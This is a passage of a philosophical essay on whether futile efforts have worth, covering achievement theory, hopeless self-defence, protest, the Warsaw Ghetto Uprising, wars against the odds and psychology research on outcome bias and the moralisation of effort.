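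A better reply for the crew is that trying to save the lives in the valley is good because those lives matter, which is what Carneades wanted the Stoics to admit. The attempt can then have worth as a fitting response to something valuable, in addition to whatever it achieves. This reply abandons the Stoic claim that virtue is the only good, but conduct can have value even if that claim is false. Aristotle held a view of this kind. According to Klein, he thought that successful virtuous action is more worth choosing than a good intention that fails, but that we praise and blame people for the intention because they can't control the rest. Someone deciding what to do should therefore still want the result, even if nobody will blame them for failing to achieve it.

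### Achievement and failure

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford explains more exactly what might be good about the attempt. Bradford argues that an achievement needs a process that is both difficult and competent. A difficult process takes effort, which exercises the will, and competence, which means roughly knowing what one is doing, exercises reason. Bradford thinks that a good life includes using these abilities well, and that using them together in one project is worth more than using each separately.

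An achievement need not produce anything valuable. Climbing Everest is an achievement even though nothing comes of it, while taking a helicopter to the top is not. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Bradford's example of two equally good novels by Smith and Jones, where Jones had to struggle against many obstacles to write his. On this account, the struggle makes Jones's novel the greater achievement. Success through luck alone is not an achievement. Bradford's later chapter *Failure* gives the example of a man who has never played golf and swings in the wrong direction, but a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. Similarly, if the town's untested scheme worked for a reason its author had never considered, it would save the town but would not be much of an achievement for the author.

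A failure can also be an achievement. If the repair crew works hard and competently, its work has the value of an achievement even if the dam bursts. That answers Carneades without turning the rescue into a game, because the value comes from the effort and skill the work requires. It also answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. Someone who only wants to have tried can succeed easily, but Bradford distinguishes success from achievement, and easy successes such as peeling a banana or buying a lottery ticket are not achievements.

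Difficulty may be the wrong thing to value, however. The reviewer describes a poet who writes superb short poems in effortless bursts of inspiration, and asks whether none of them is an achievement for her. Similarly, at the dam, a veteran frees a jammed gate in ten minutes, while a beginner takes all night to free one just like it. It seems strange to rate the beginner's work higher if the town would want the veteran's skill. Taken alone, the account would also favour moving sandbags by hand over using a truck, just as climbers prefer walking to taking a helicopter. The reason to use the truck is that people's lives depend on the sandbags.

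In *Failure*, Bradford adds that failing can be bad in itself, not just the absence of something good. People often aim at one thing rather than another. A runner, for example, may aim to finish a marathon without stopping to walk. If she walks, she has failed, but if a tornado cancels the race, she has neither succeeded nor failed. The crew wants the dam to hold rather than burst, so if it bursts, they have failed, and that failure can be bad in itself, apart from the deaths.

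Bradford sets out several possible answers to the open question of how the good of the attempt compares with the bad of the failure. The invented scores below show what four of these answers imply for a crew that does excellent work and has a 0.2 percent chance of success. The scores leave out the value of the lives.

| View | Score if the dam holds | Score if it bursts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
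| The attempt counts most | 12 | 8 | 8.01 |
| The result counts most | 12 | −8 | −7.96 |
| The attempt counts only if it succeeds | 12 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Failure turns the attempt's value into a loss | 12 | −10 | −9.96 |

At such odds, the average depends almost entirely on the score for failing. Bradford leans towards the view in the top row but doesn't consider the arguments decisive. Under the views with negative averages, a crew whose members cared only about how their own lives went would do better to stay at home, even though their work would save ten people on average. This isn't a good argument for staying at home, because ten lives are worth more than the crew's record. But it does mean we can't assume that trying at very long odds is good for the people who try.

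The crew could also improve its score by changing its aim. Bradford thinks that people's ends are up to them and can change as a project develops. A crew that aims only to raise the odds of the dam holding will probably succeed, even if the dam bursts. That is close to what Yudkowsky proposes. But the crew's reaction when the water comes may reveal what it wanted. Bradford describes a college sprinter who tells himself at the starting line that he is faster than Usain Bolt. If he is thrilled to come second, then trying to beat Bolt was only a way to run well. By the same reasoning, a crew that has raised the odds and is devastated when the dam bursts was trying to hold the dam all along.

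This account gives less support to impossible aims. Bradford suggests that someone who sets such an aim is reasoning badly, and that the aim may not be a real end. A crew that knew the dam was certain to burst could hardly achieve anything by trying to hold it, though the crew might still have reasons of honour or protest to stay.

### What conduct can decide

Most of what conduct value can add to a council's ranking of plans comes from faithfulness, because a plan can itself involve keeping or breaking a promise, and telling people the truth or deceiving them. The other three kinds of praise are less useful for choosing between plans. Any of the plans could attract people with good or bad motives. Skill mostly affects the chance of success, which the council has already estimated. The sacrifice a plan requires is a reason to choose a different one.

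The worth of trying well can decide between plans with equal prospects. Telling the truth and leaving a record saves as many lives on average as doing nothing new, so the council should prefer it, unless the truth would do some harm that the figures leave out. Similarly, if two contractors offer the same repair at the same price, with the same effect on the odds of success, but one would mislead its workers about the danger, the council has good reason to hire the other.

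Because the dam will almost certainly burst with or without the repairs, people can easily think the two choices are equal when they aren't. Someone who prefers telling the truth and keeping a record to steady repair has judged that honest conduct is worth more than ten expected lives, whether or not they notice.

The loss is often much smaller, because a town can do some of both. Suppose telling everyone the truth takes a twentieth of the crews' time and the repair loses a twentieth of its effect. Honesty then reduces the expected number of lives saved by half a life. Many people would accept that loss but not a loss of ten. Kant, the Stoics and Krishna give no figure, so a council that wants to trade conduct against the chance of success has to choose its own weight.

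## Resistance that cannot succeed

Unlike a crew's failed attempt to hold a dam, resisting an attacker usually hurts someone, and most philosophers of self-defence think that only the harm it prevents can justify this. On this view, a victim with no chance of stopping an attack seems to have no right to fight back. Kant held that a good will keeps its worth even when it achieves nothing, but this doesn't settle whether the victim may act at all.

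### The success condition

Under the success condition, harming an attacker is justified only if it averts the threat or has a reasonable chance of doing so. This condition is usually paired with necessity, which requires the defender to use the least harmful means that would work, and proportionality, which forbids harm that is excessive compared with the harm averted. Flanigan (2023) points out that a futile act breaks the necessity rule as well as the success condition, since an act that can't stop an attack can't be necessary for stopping it.

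Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, imagines a killer who is slowly killing an innocent woman. She can scratch his arm, but nothing she does can stop or delay him, or make anyone less likely to attack in future. Husak expects almost everyone to think she may scratch him. Under the success condition she may not, and a friend who is equally unable to stop the killer may not help her. The friend may even have a duty to hold her back. The condition would also give stronger attackers more protection, because victims may do less to an attacker who is more certain to win.

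Husak admits that the case is unrealistic, since real victims can rarely be sure that resistance is useless. He asks whether anyone would tell the woman not to scratch the killer if she had a 1 percent chance of preventing some harm. The maximising rule gives an answer that depends on how badly she would hurt him. Let p be the chance that her act averts the threat, T the harm he threatens, h the harm she does to him, and w the weight his harm receives compared with hers. She may then act if

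p × T ≥ w × h

The table uses invented scores of 1,000 for a death, 20 for a broken wrist and 1 for a scratch.

| What she does to the killer | Chance needed if his harm counts in full | Chance needed if it counts a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Scratches his arm | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Breaks his wrist | 2% | 0.2% |
| Kills him | 100% | 10% |

A slim chance of success is therefore enough to justify minor resistance, but it can be too small to justify killing. If the chance is exactly zero, even the scratch fails the test, unless harm to the killer has no moral weight.

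Flanigan lists some quick answers that most philosophers reject. One is that the woman acts wrongly but deserves no blame, though most people think she does nothing wrong. Another is that resistance deters other attackers, but in Husak's case it deters nobody. A third is that the killer deserves to suffer. That might be true, but it would be just as good a reason to hurt him a year later, so it doesn't explain what is special about resisting during the attack.

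The philosopher Gerhard Øverland argues that attackers forfeit their protection against harm, so even a minor benefit to the victim can justify hurting them. Flanigan replies that a person needs a good reason to harm someone, even someone who has no right to complain. Benbaji and Statman (2021), in *Against Moral Taint*, also reject solving the problem by basing self-defence on justice, which they think has unacceptable results in other cases. They think a victim may use force only to protect a threatened interest of hers, and that in hopeless cases the best candidate is her honour.

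### Defending honour or moral standing

Daniel Statman first proposed this answer in a 2008 article, which Hereth quotes at length in *Honorable Survivors* (2022). Statman argues that an attacker threatens the victim's honour as well as her body, because he treats her as a mere object. She can't meet this second threat just by thinking well of herself. She has to show the attacker, herself and any audience, through concrete acts, that she is more than something "to be trodden upon". Determined resistance always reaffirms her honour, even if it is hopeless in other ways, so it meets the success condition. Like Yudkowsky's dignity points, Statman's account gives an achievable aim to people who will probably lose.

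The account needs a limit on how much harm a victim may do to defend her honour. Insults threaten honour too, but nobody may break a person's arm over an insult. According to Flanigan, Statman lets the victim do as much harm as would be proportionate to the physical attack, but only if she can't stop that attack. He admits that this is odd, since she is supposed to be defending only her honour.

Honour is also an uncomfortable value to rely on. People have used it to justify duels and honour killings, and someone who had already lost their honour would have nothing left to defend. Jeff McMahan therefore speaks of defending dignity, and Helen Frowe of defending moral standing. But people can't lose the equal worth that these words usually refer to, so Statman thinks a threat to take it away would be empty. A victim could still affirm her standing by resisting. Flanigan doubts that this justifies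 violence, because people may not normally hurt others to affirm something.

In Frowe's main example, Fran can't stop Eric from raping her but can break his wrist. Frowe thinks a broken limb is roughly proportionate to the attack on Fran's standing. She limits the account in two ways. The attack on a victim's standing is less serious than the physical attack, though it becomes more serious as the physical attack does. It also ends when the physical attack ends, so Fran isn't permitted to find Eric the next day and break his wrist.

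Flanigan objects that nearly every assault also attacks the victim's standing, so Frowe's account would allow more force in ordinary self-defence too. Suppose death scores 100, a beating that leaves the victim in a wheelchair scores 75, and the insult to her standing is 40 percent as bad as the beating, or 30. The beating and the insult together score 105, so killing the attacker would be proportionate if it were the only way to stop him, although neither harm justifies it alone. Flanigan allows that Frowe might be right about this, but wants an independent reason to believe it.

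In *Necessity and Liability*, Bowen (2016) questions the time limit, arguing that once an attack is under way, the attacker has already treated the victim as an object. If Fran then breaks Eric's wrist, she restores her honour instead of defending it, and she could restore it just as well the next day. Frowe could reply that the threat to honour continues for as long as the attack does. But then less of the threat remains as the attack goes on, so Fran may do less to Eric near the end than at the beginning, which Bowen considers absurd.

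### Why the victim must strike and not only speak

Bowen also asks why anyone needs to hurt an attacker to affirm their honour. During the Salt March, Gandhi's followers met the brutality of British soldiers with peaceful protest. If a harmless act affirms honour equally well, the necessity rule forbids the harmful one. Statman had replied that Gandhi was safe from humiliation only because he had stopped caring about honour. Bowen thinks this misses the point, because people who can protect their honour only by hurting someone should change their idea of honour. He concedes that violence might still be permissible while other people hold the old idea.

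Hereth turns this into a dilemma. If victims who don't fight back keep their honour, then fighting back isn't necessary to protect it, and the original puzzle returns. If they lose their honour, they ought to feel ashamed and others may respect them less. Hereth finds that conclusion repugnant when applied to survivors of rape or to Jews who did not fight the Nazis. Victims under such extreme duress deserve no blame for what they do or fail to do, and simply recognising that one is being wronged can be a form of resistance.

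Someone defending honour could reply that resistance earns extra honour, while people who don't resist lose none. We praise a stranger who jumps into a river to save a child without condemning everyone who stays on the bank. This reply removes the insult to other victims, but it also gives up Statman's solution, because a person who earns extra honour isn't defending anything that was under threat. Hereth's argument is therefore strong against honour as a form of self-defence, but it doesn't show that Fran acts wrongly, a question Hereth leaves open.

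Husak agrees with Statman that the woman's resistance achieves something, but doubts that it is honour. She might scratch the killer out of hatred, without caring about her honour. In Husak's view, her act is right because it follows the principle that good should not give in to evil. A world where people follow this principle is better than one where they don't, even if it is better for nobody in particular.

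He adds that she may have a good reason to act even if following the principle creates no value. Similarly, parents have a good reason to be sad when their child dies, although their sadness may not make the world better.

The principle applies only while the attack lasts, because afterwards there is nothing left to resist. It also needs a rule of proportionality. If the woman could break the killer's arms and legs, she would harm him much more, and at some point that harm might outweigh the good of refusing to give in.

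Husak can't say where that point is, and he allows that the good may be tiny. Someone could instead propose that good needs to resist evil only when resisting has useful results. Husak knows of no argument that would persuade someone who prefers this version. His account describes the common intuition accurately, but it gives people who lack that intuition little reason to adopt it.

### Resistance as protest

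Flanigan argues that hopeless resistance is a protest, a way of expressing one's rejection of a wrong, and not a form of defence. The main example is Frederick Douglass's 1855 account of fighting a "slave breaker" named Covey. When Covey asked whether he meant to keep resisting, Douglass answered that he did, "come what might", because Covey had treated him like a brute for six months. Covey never beat him again, but Douglass had decided to fight whether or not it worked.

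On this account, protest is right when it fits the wrong, as thanks fit a kindness. It must be aimed at the people responsible and must not be excessive. It must also be adequate, meaning strong enough for the wrong. Adequacy is a lower limit on protest, unlike necessity, which is an upper limit on defensive force.

Flanigan uses adequacy to explain why a victim may strike instead of only speaking. Saying "no" would express the victim's rejection of a grave wrong, but it may be too little, just as a quick "thanks" is too little for someone who has saved your life. A fitting response is not a duty, however. People may decide not to blame someone who deserves it, and victims may decide not to fight, for their own safety or for a better strategy. Flanigan's account avoids Hereth's objection because it implies that victims who don't resist lose nothing and do nothing wrong.

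Flanigan thinks protest normally doesn't justify killing, since someone who can kill an attacker can usually stop the attack. The question is harder when a person can kill one agent of an oppressive system but can't stop the system. Whether that killing could be a fitting protest depends on how responsible the agent is for the system's wrongs, and on whether killing someone can express anything to them or to the group they serve.

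Non-violent protest is a harder problem for the account. Flanigan replies that it often requires more sacrifice from victims than violence does, and that they don't owe their attackers the extra sacrifice. When it requires no more, Flanigan considers it gracious rather than fitting, because it offers attackers a love they haven't earned. This seems to dismiss non-violence too quickly, since Flanigan calls the Salt March a powerful expression of protest and it is unclear what violence would have added. Flanigan also doesn't explain fit in terms of anything more basic, so people who disagree about whether a march is adequate have little basis for argument.

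The idea that protest can be worthwhile without results is older. Thomas Hill's *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979) considers people who protest against an injustice with no reasonable hope of doing any good. In a passage Flanigan quotes, Hill writes that what makes such protest commendable "is not intended results but the underlying values expressed". He bases it on a duty to dissociate oneself from evil. Bernard Boxill argued that people who protest give themselves evidence of their own self-respect. Flanigan prefers not to rely on any such benefit, because a protest might fail to produce it. A person could come away from a protest feeling humiliated, for example, and still have been right to make it. (Robert Nozick's symbolic utility offers a way to include what an act stands for in a calculation of its value.)

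### Protest that changes no policy

In February 2003 about 1.5 million people marched through London against the planned invasion of Iraq, and Britain took part in the invasion anyway. In *What's the Point of Protest?*, Parry (2023) argues that such a march can have value even if it had no chance of stopping the war. He starts from the marchers' slogan, "Not in My Name". The British government said the war would protect British people, so it was using their interests to justify an invasion that many of those people thought was wrong.

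Parry compares them to Gina, a young unemployed woman whose city evicts people to make room for a shopping centre. The city justifies the project by citing the jobs it will create for young people. Gina has put no money into the project, but the city is doing it partly for her sake. By objecting in public, she withdraws her support from that justification, much as an investor might sell shares in a company, and so preserves her integrity. This argument gives a reason to protest only to people whose interests the leaders have cited.

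Tena Thau replies to Parry in an essay with the same title, *What's the Point of Protest?* (LSE, 2023). Thau thinks that people boycott companies because boycotts work, and that a boycott with no chance of making a difference would have no moral value, though taking part might feel good. Trying to avoid complicity in a harm can also distract people from ending it. For example, fossil fuel companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars encouraging people to think about their own carbon footprints, which draws attention away from the companies' emissions.

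Thau adds that a protest can have a high expected value even if it probably won't succeed, and rough figures for the march support this. If each day of marching counts as a lost day of life, the march used up about 4,100 years, or roughly 100 lives with 40 years left to live. Thau puts the deaths in the war at over 300,000. On these figures, about a 1 in 3,000 chance of preventing the war would be enough to justify the march, without any appeal to integrity.

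That calculation can't show whether a protest with no chance of success has value. Parry thinks Gina has a reason to object even if the city will certainly build the shopping centre, while Thau thinks this reason disappears once the protest can't help anybody. Thau's warning about complacency is convincing but compatible with Parry's view if integrity matters much less than stopping the harm.

Flanigan, with Ten-Herng Lai, has also applied the idea of fitting protest to climate activism. In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification*, on the Blog of the APA, Flanigan argues that we should judge militant climate action first by what the protesters said and how well they said it, and only then by what they achieved. The conditions for fitting protest still apply, so activists who block a road and mainly delay commuters can't defend the blockade as fitting protest unless the commuters share responsibility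 for the harm being protested.

Many victims of climate change may be unable to protest to the people responsible. McLaughlin (2023), in *Climate Resistance and the Far Future*, points out that the worst effects may come long after the emissions that caused them. Later victims will then find it harder to assert themselves, show solidarity and give testimony, all of which depend on being able to address someone. If McLaughlin is right, people alive today can protest in a way that later victims can't.

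A protest that fails now may also help a later one succeed. In *The Intrinsic Value of Protest*, Medina and Gâlgău (2026) observe that liberation often takes many generations and needs communities that can keep resisting without losing hope. Someone who judges a protest only by whether it changes this year's policy will underestimate its effect on the chance of success.

### The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising

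Philosophers who write about hopeless resistance often discuss the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of April 1943. In the summer of 1942 the Germans had deported about 300,000 Jews from the ghetto and murdered them at the Treblinka death camp. Members of the Jewish youth movements concluded that the Germans planned to kill everyone who was left, and prepared to fight.

Statman writes that the fighters were almost certain to die and fought for their honour, and quotes a leader of the Jewish resistance who spoke of a struggle for "three lines in history". If they were not fighting to save lives, the success condition would seem to forbid them to kill German soldiers in self-defence. Statman finds this implication shocking and appeals to honour to avoid it. Flanigan argues that the threat of extermination was so grave a wrong that no milder protest could have been an adequate response.

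The fighters had practical aims as well. In *Armed Resistance in the Ghettos*, Ochayon quotes Zivia Lubetkin, a member of the Jewish Fighting Organization, on its decision to kill Jews who had helped the Germans with the deportations. The group wanted everyone to know that "there would be reprisals for every criminal act committed against Jews". It believed the Germans could not find its members without informers. It also wanted to replace the Jewish council the Germans had set up, which had urged people to report for deportation.

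The fighters also encouraged everyone else in the ghetto to hide, and about 50,000 people did so in underground bunkers. This made it much harder for the Germans to deport them. Some fighters survived the war, including Marek Edelman, one of the uprising's commanders.

The fighters could not have defeated the German army, but they could hope to delay deportations, frighten informers and help some people escape. Even the "three lines in history" were meant for readers who might learn from them. This makes the uprising a poor test of whether resistance can be right when it achieves nothing. Someone who cares only about results could defend much of it, because nearly everyone in the ghetto was going to be killed anyway.

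Most people would probably still approve of the uprising if it had not delayed a single deportation. The accounts based on honour, protest and refusing to give in to evil are all attempts to explain why. Flanigan's account is harder to apply here than it appears, because the fighters killed soldiers without being able to stop the deportations. It justifies those killings only if the soldiers shared enough responsibility and killing them could express something to them or to the German state.

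### Wars that will probably be lost

Just war theory, the body of thought about when war is justified, has a similar rule that a country should not go to war, even to defend itself, without a reasonable prospect of success. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes "reasonable" to mean "not very low" and asks whether the rule counts against Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion of February 2022. International law has no such requirement. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence without mentioning the chance of success.

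The rule seems to benefit bullies, since victims have less right to resist a more powerful invader. Lang thinks this objection relies too heavily on comparing a country to one person who stands up to a stronger one. A person who resists a bully mostly risks their own safety, but a government that fights a hopeless war orders soldiers to risk their lives, and the fighting kills civilians and destroys cities.

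A country might also avoid bloodshed by surrendering. Suppose an invader promises to hurt nobody as long as it meets no resistance. A country that resisted would then be fighting only for its political independence, and it is unclear whether that is worth killing for. Lang answers that nobody should trust such a promise from an invader willing to slaughter people to get its way. Independence may also be worth more than the right to vote, because people under permanent domination can lose their self-respect.

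In Lang's main argument, a mugger threatens to kill a man unless he hands over £50. The man may not kill the mugger to save £50, but he may push him away. If the mugger then tries to kill him, the man may defend his life with deadly force. The mugger's threat to kill him for pushing back shouldn't take away his right to do so. Similarly, a country may resist an invader with limited force, and may fight for its people's lives if the invader responds by killing them.

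This explains why an invaded country doesn't have to give in to a threat, but the argument works best when deadly force could succeed. Lang accepts that leaders must still ask whether they have a decent chance of success. He thinks they should not choose a course that will predictably end in mass slaughter, unless they suspect that surrender would lead to enslavement or mass killing anyway.

A simple calculation shows how much this exception matters. Suppose that a war would kill d of the country's people whoever won, that an occupation would kill another k on average, and that the country's chance of winning is p. Counting only its own people's lives, it should fight if

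p × k ≥ d

If the war would kill 50,000 people and the occupation 100,000, the country needs at least a 50 percent chance of winning for fighting to save as many lives as it takes. If the occupier would kill 500,000, a 10 percent chance is enough. With a 2 percent chance against that occupier, fighting would save 10,000 people on average and kill 50,000, a net loss of 40,000 lives. Someone who still favours fighting must value the resistance itself at 40,000 lives or more, or independence at 2 million or more, since the country would keep it only one time in 50. These figures are invented, but they show why honour or protest can justify a minor injury far more easily than a war.

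Lang concludes that Ukraine has no principled reason not to resist, but that its government's decisions get harder as the expected deaths rise, because independence can't make up for every other loss.

### Who bears the cost

People in the ghettos often had to risk the lives of others to resist. Baruch Shub lived in the small ghetto of Radoszkowicze, where the Germans counted the Jews every day and threatened to kill several for each one who escaped. A group of 15 to 20 young people wanted to join the partisans fighting in the forest, and the rest of the community begged them to stay. Shub left. About a year later, after two others left, the Germans executed all but 25 of the 350 people still there. Shub later said that he had left "irresponsibly and maybe recklessly".

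Although the Germans were responsible for those murders, the young people still had to consider what the Germans would do to everyone else, and none of the accounts of hopeless resistance removes that duty. Flanigan observes that victims who protest less than a wrong deserves usually fail only themselves, so they can excuse themselves from doing more, but they can't excuse themselves in the same way from a risk they impose on their neighbours. Husak's account has a similar gap. Even if the world is better when good doesn't give in to evil, we would still need to know whose lives people may risk to make it so.

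The answer partly depends on what the others could hope for if nobody resisted. Someone who is about to be murdered anyway loses little when a neighbour fights back, which is how the fighters in Warsaw saw their situation. It is dangerous to assume that other people have so little to lose, as the person who devised the untested dam scheme did about the town. Assuming the opposite is also dangerous. In several ghettos the Jewish councils believed the Germans would spare useful workers, and told people they would be safe if they cooperated.

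Resistance also used money that could have helped people survive. Edelman recalled that a revolver in Warsaw cost 3,000 to 15,000 zlotys, while hiding a Jew outside the ghetto cost 2,000 to 5,000. His interviewer, Hanna Krall, pointed out that the price of one gun could hide a person for a month, or perhaps two or three people. Edelman replied that the fighters had never faced that exact choice, and that perhaps it was better that they hadn't. He added that a gun could save a Jew from blackmailers. The Jewish Fighting Organization took much of its money from the Jewish council, the ghetto's bank and rich people, and jailed some who refused to pay. Many of those who paid for the weapons therefore had not chosen to.

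People can also agree to share a risk. The 50,000 who hid in the bunkers took part in the resistance, which gave the fighters a stronger claim to act for the ghetto than the young people of Radoszkowicze had for theirs. Lang thinks popular support can help justify a war that is unlikely to succeed, as long as citizens have adequate information about the odds. If a government exaggerates its chances of success so that people keep fighting, it can't then cite their support as a reason to continue.

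## How people judge effort that achieves nothing

Arguments that a hopeless attempt has worth often rely on a reaction to an example, such as the approval most people feel when Husak's victim scratches her killer. Psychologists have studied several related reactions, and their experiments give some idea of how far to trust such reactions.

### Judging decisions by their results

In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments on outcome bias, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and add five years to his life, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician chose the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, although the odds were the same. Across all the matched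 cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still rated the decisions that had turned out well higher than the others. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

In another experiment, with longer odds, forty students judged a man who could take $20 for certain or a 10 percent chance of $200, which have the same expected value. On a scale from −30 to 30, the gamble scored 2.1 if he won and −4.2 if he lost. Taking the $20 scored 14.6 if the gamble would have lost and 8.7 if it would have won. The students rated the safe choice higher than the gamble, even when the gamble would have paid off.

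In the last experiment, the person who reasoned better lost. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two versions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, than after a red card. Among students who read that both draws had won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. Among those who read that both had lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

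*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations.

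Only 44 people in this replication said results should not count, and even they rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher than failed ones. Most of the others thought results should count, unlike the few students whom Baron and Hershey asked. Many people may use "a good decision" partly to mean one that turned out well. Neither experiment included people who never learned the result, so it is unclear whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them.

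Outcome bias makes people judge failed attempts more harshly, so it can't explain why people admire them. If it applies when success is very unlikely, people will think worse of the dam repairs than they should, because the repairs nearly always fail. It could also make a bad plan look wise, because people in the rare town that tried the untested scheme and survived would probably conclude that their council had chosen well.

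### Praise for effort that adds nothing

People also tend to see hard work as a sign of good character, even when the extra work produces nothing. Psychologists call this the moralisation of effort. *The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies with 5,502 people, covering paid work, personal fitness and charitable fundraising. Participants rated people who made more effort as more moral and gave them more money, even when the effort added nothing to the quantity, quality or economic value of the result. Replications in South Korea and France found similar patterns.

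*The Valorization of Effort*, a thesis from the University of California, Irvine, describes two experiments in which participants read about two workers, one of whom tried harder, and rated both. They considered the harder worker more moral, even after the analysis adjusted for how warm, competent and productive each worker seemed. The adjustment for productivity matters because readers may assume that someone who tries harder will eventually get more done. In the second experiment, participants were also willing to pay the harder worker about $1,000 a year more for the same amount of work. The effect did not depend on their politics or on how strongly they believed in the Protestant work ethic.

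The finding has also held up in Germany and Mexico, where Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, replicated one of Celniker and colleagues' studies. Fillon (2025), in *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?*, recommended the finished work for Peer Community in Registered Reports, a platform that reviews research plans before researchers have the data, which makes it harder to report only the analyses that worked. But *See me, judge me, pay me* notes that earlier experiments concerned only men, mostly in paid jobs, so it extends the research to women and unpaid care.

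In a comparison like the one between the two workers, the job gets done either way, and the extra effort is useless because less would have achieved the same thing. This is closer to the beginner who takes all night to free a jammed gate than to a crew whose dam bursts. Participants also judged the workers' character, and someone can admire a worker's character while thinking the extra work was a waste of time.

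### Giving more when giving hurts

Olivola and Shafir (2011), in *The Martyrdom Effect*, looked at what people do for a cause as well as whom they admire. Some students imagined a charity picnic for victims of the 2004 tsunami and others a five-mile charity run, and each said whether they would attend and how much they would give. Among the 96 students in the analysis, those offered the run said they would give $23.87 on average and those offered the picnic $13.88, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. In a second version, about Hurricane Katrina, the averages were $26.33 for the run and $16.59 for the picnic, a difference of 0.51 standard deviations.

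A further experiment used real money and pain. Each of 36 students had $5 to divide between themselves and a group pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Half of the students could give to the pool only if they kept both hands in water at 10°C for a minute. They gave $4.17 on average, compared with $3.18 from students who could give without pain, again a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. None of the 18 students who faced the cold water kept all their money, even though doing so would have let them avoid it. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be from almost zero to about 1.4 standard deviations.

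People seem to respond to the presence of hardship more than to its amount. When Olivola and Shafir varied the length of the charity run from one mile to 20, donations did not rise with distance. Other students wanted more pay to run further, so people could tell that the longer runs would be harder. Because the reaction doesn't grow with the hardship, it is a poor guide to how much hardship a plan is worth. Two later experiments suggested that suffering for a cause makes a contribution feel more meaningful, and that the effect is strongest for causes that involve human suffering, as the dam does.

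The effect seemed to disappear when people saw the easy option beside the hard one. 76 percent of students in the tsunami version and 68 percent in the Katrina version preferred the picnic to the run. Olivola and Shafir conclude that pain feels pointless once people know they could do the same good without it. This is plausible, but the comparison is not quite fair, because these students said which event they would rather attend, not how much they would give. Even among students who saw only one event, slightly more were willing to attend the picnic.

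Researchers have checked the martyrdom effect less than they have checked outcome bias. *More pain, more prosocial?* (Rahal, 2024) sets out an approved plan to replicate three of the five experiments, not including the cold-water game, with a much better chance of detecting an effect. The results do not seem to have appeared. There is reason for caution in how similar research has fared. Zwaan, Nosek and Errington, with many co-workers, tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences published between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded for about half of them.

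A newer result in *Dissociable after-effects of prosocial acts* may conflict with Olivola and Shafir's. In that study, which recorded brain activity, people valued effort when they worked for themselves but treated it as a drawback when they worked for others. Both results could be right, because the newer study looked at reactions after the effort, whereas Olivola and Shafir asked people to give before they suffered.

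### An explanation that could undermine the praise

Celniker and colleagues think that valuing useless effort looks irrational but comes from a "deeply rational" way of choosing people to cooperate with. Nine experiments by Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) support the idea that people look for willingness in a partner. Given a choice between a partner who was more able to help and one who was more willing, people often preferred the willing one even when this left them immediately worse off. They may have done so partly because the choice improved their own moral reputation.

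Someone who doubts that useless effort has any worth can turn this explanation into a debunking argument, which explains a belief in a way that removes the reason to hold it:

1. People do better if they cooperate with partners who are willing to work for others.
2. They can't observe willingness directly, so they use visible effort as a sign of it.
3. Their reaction to effort is quick and doesn't depend on whether the effort is useful.
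4. They would therefore admire useless effort whether or not it had any worth.
5. Their admiration is therefore weak evidence that it has worth.

The argument from partner choice makes people's admiration weaker evidence that useless effort has worth, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that useless effort has worth. They expect a 90 percent chance that people would admire it if it did, and a 20 percent chance if it didn't. Finding that people do admire it should raise their confidence to about 82 percent. If they learn about partner choice and now expect an 80 percent chance of admiration even if useless effort is worthless, the same finding should raise their confidence only to about 53 percent.

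Step 3 is the most doubtful. If Olivola and Shafir are right that an easy alternative makes suffering feel pointless, people do take some account of whether effort is needed. The reaction's origin is also hard to establish. Experiments can show that people use effort to choose partners today, but not that they admire effort because doing so helped their ancestors choose well.

### Whether the praise could still be accurate

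Defenders of the intuition can reply that a belief may be true whatever caused it. Partner choice may also help explain why people care about others' lives, since that concern makes someone a better partner, but few would conclude that the lives of 10,000 people below a dam don't matter. A debunker therefore has to show that people would have the intuition even where it was mistaken, not just that it arose because it was useful.

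A stronger reply is that people who react this way may be right about character. Suppose that half of all people are reliable partners, and that 60 percent of reliable people and 30 percent of unreliable people keep working when the work makes no difference. Two-thirds of those who keep working are then reliable, so an observer has reason to trust them more even though their effort is useless. The effort becomes weaker evidence if more unreliable people keep working to win praise. If half of all unreliable people kept working, the reliable share of those who keep working would fall to about 55 percent.

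The experiments on effort did not measure whether the harder workers were better partners, so this reply is a reasonable guess, though it fits what the participants judged. *Effort Provision in a Game of Luck* considers why people work when effort can't affect the result. It distinguishes virtue ethics, which evaluates the person, from moral theories that evaluate an act by its outcomes or by duties. People who think that a hard worker has a good character are judging the person, and their judgement can be accurate even if the work was worth nothing.

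The reply therefore supports admiration for the crew better than it supports the claim that their plan was worth choosing. Defending that claim requires an argument that doesn't rely only on the intuition. Bradford's account of achievement and Flanigan's account of protest each offer one, but both also draw some support from people's reactions to examples, and the debunking argument weakens that support.

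### The choice that nobody was asked to make

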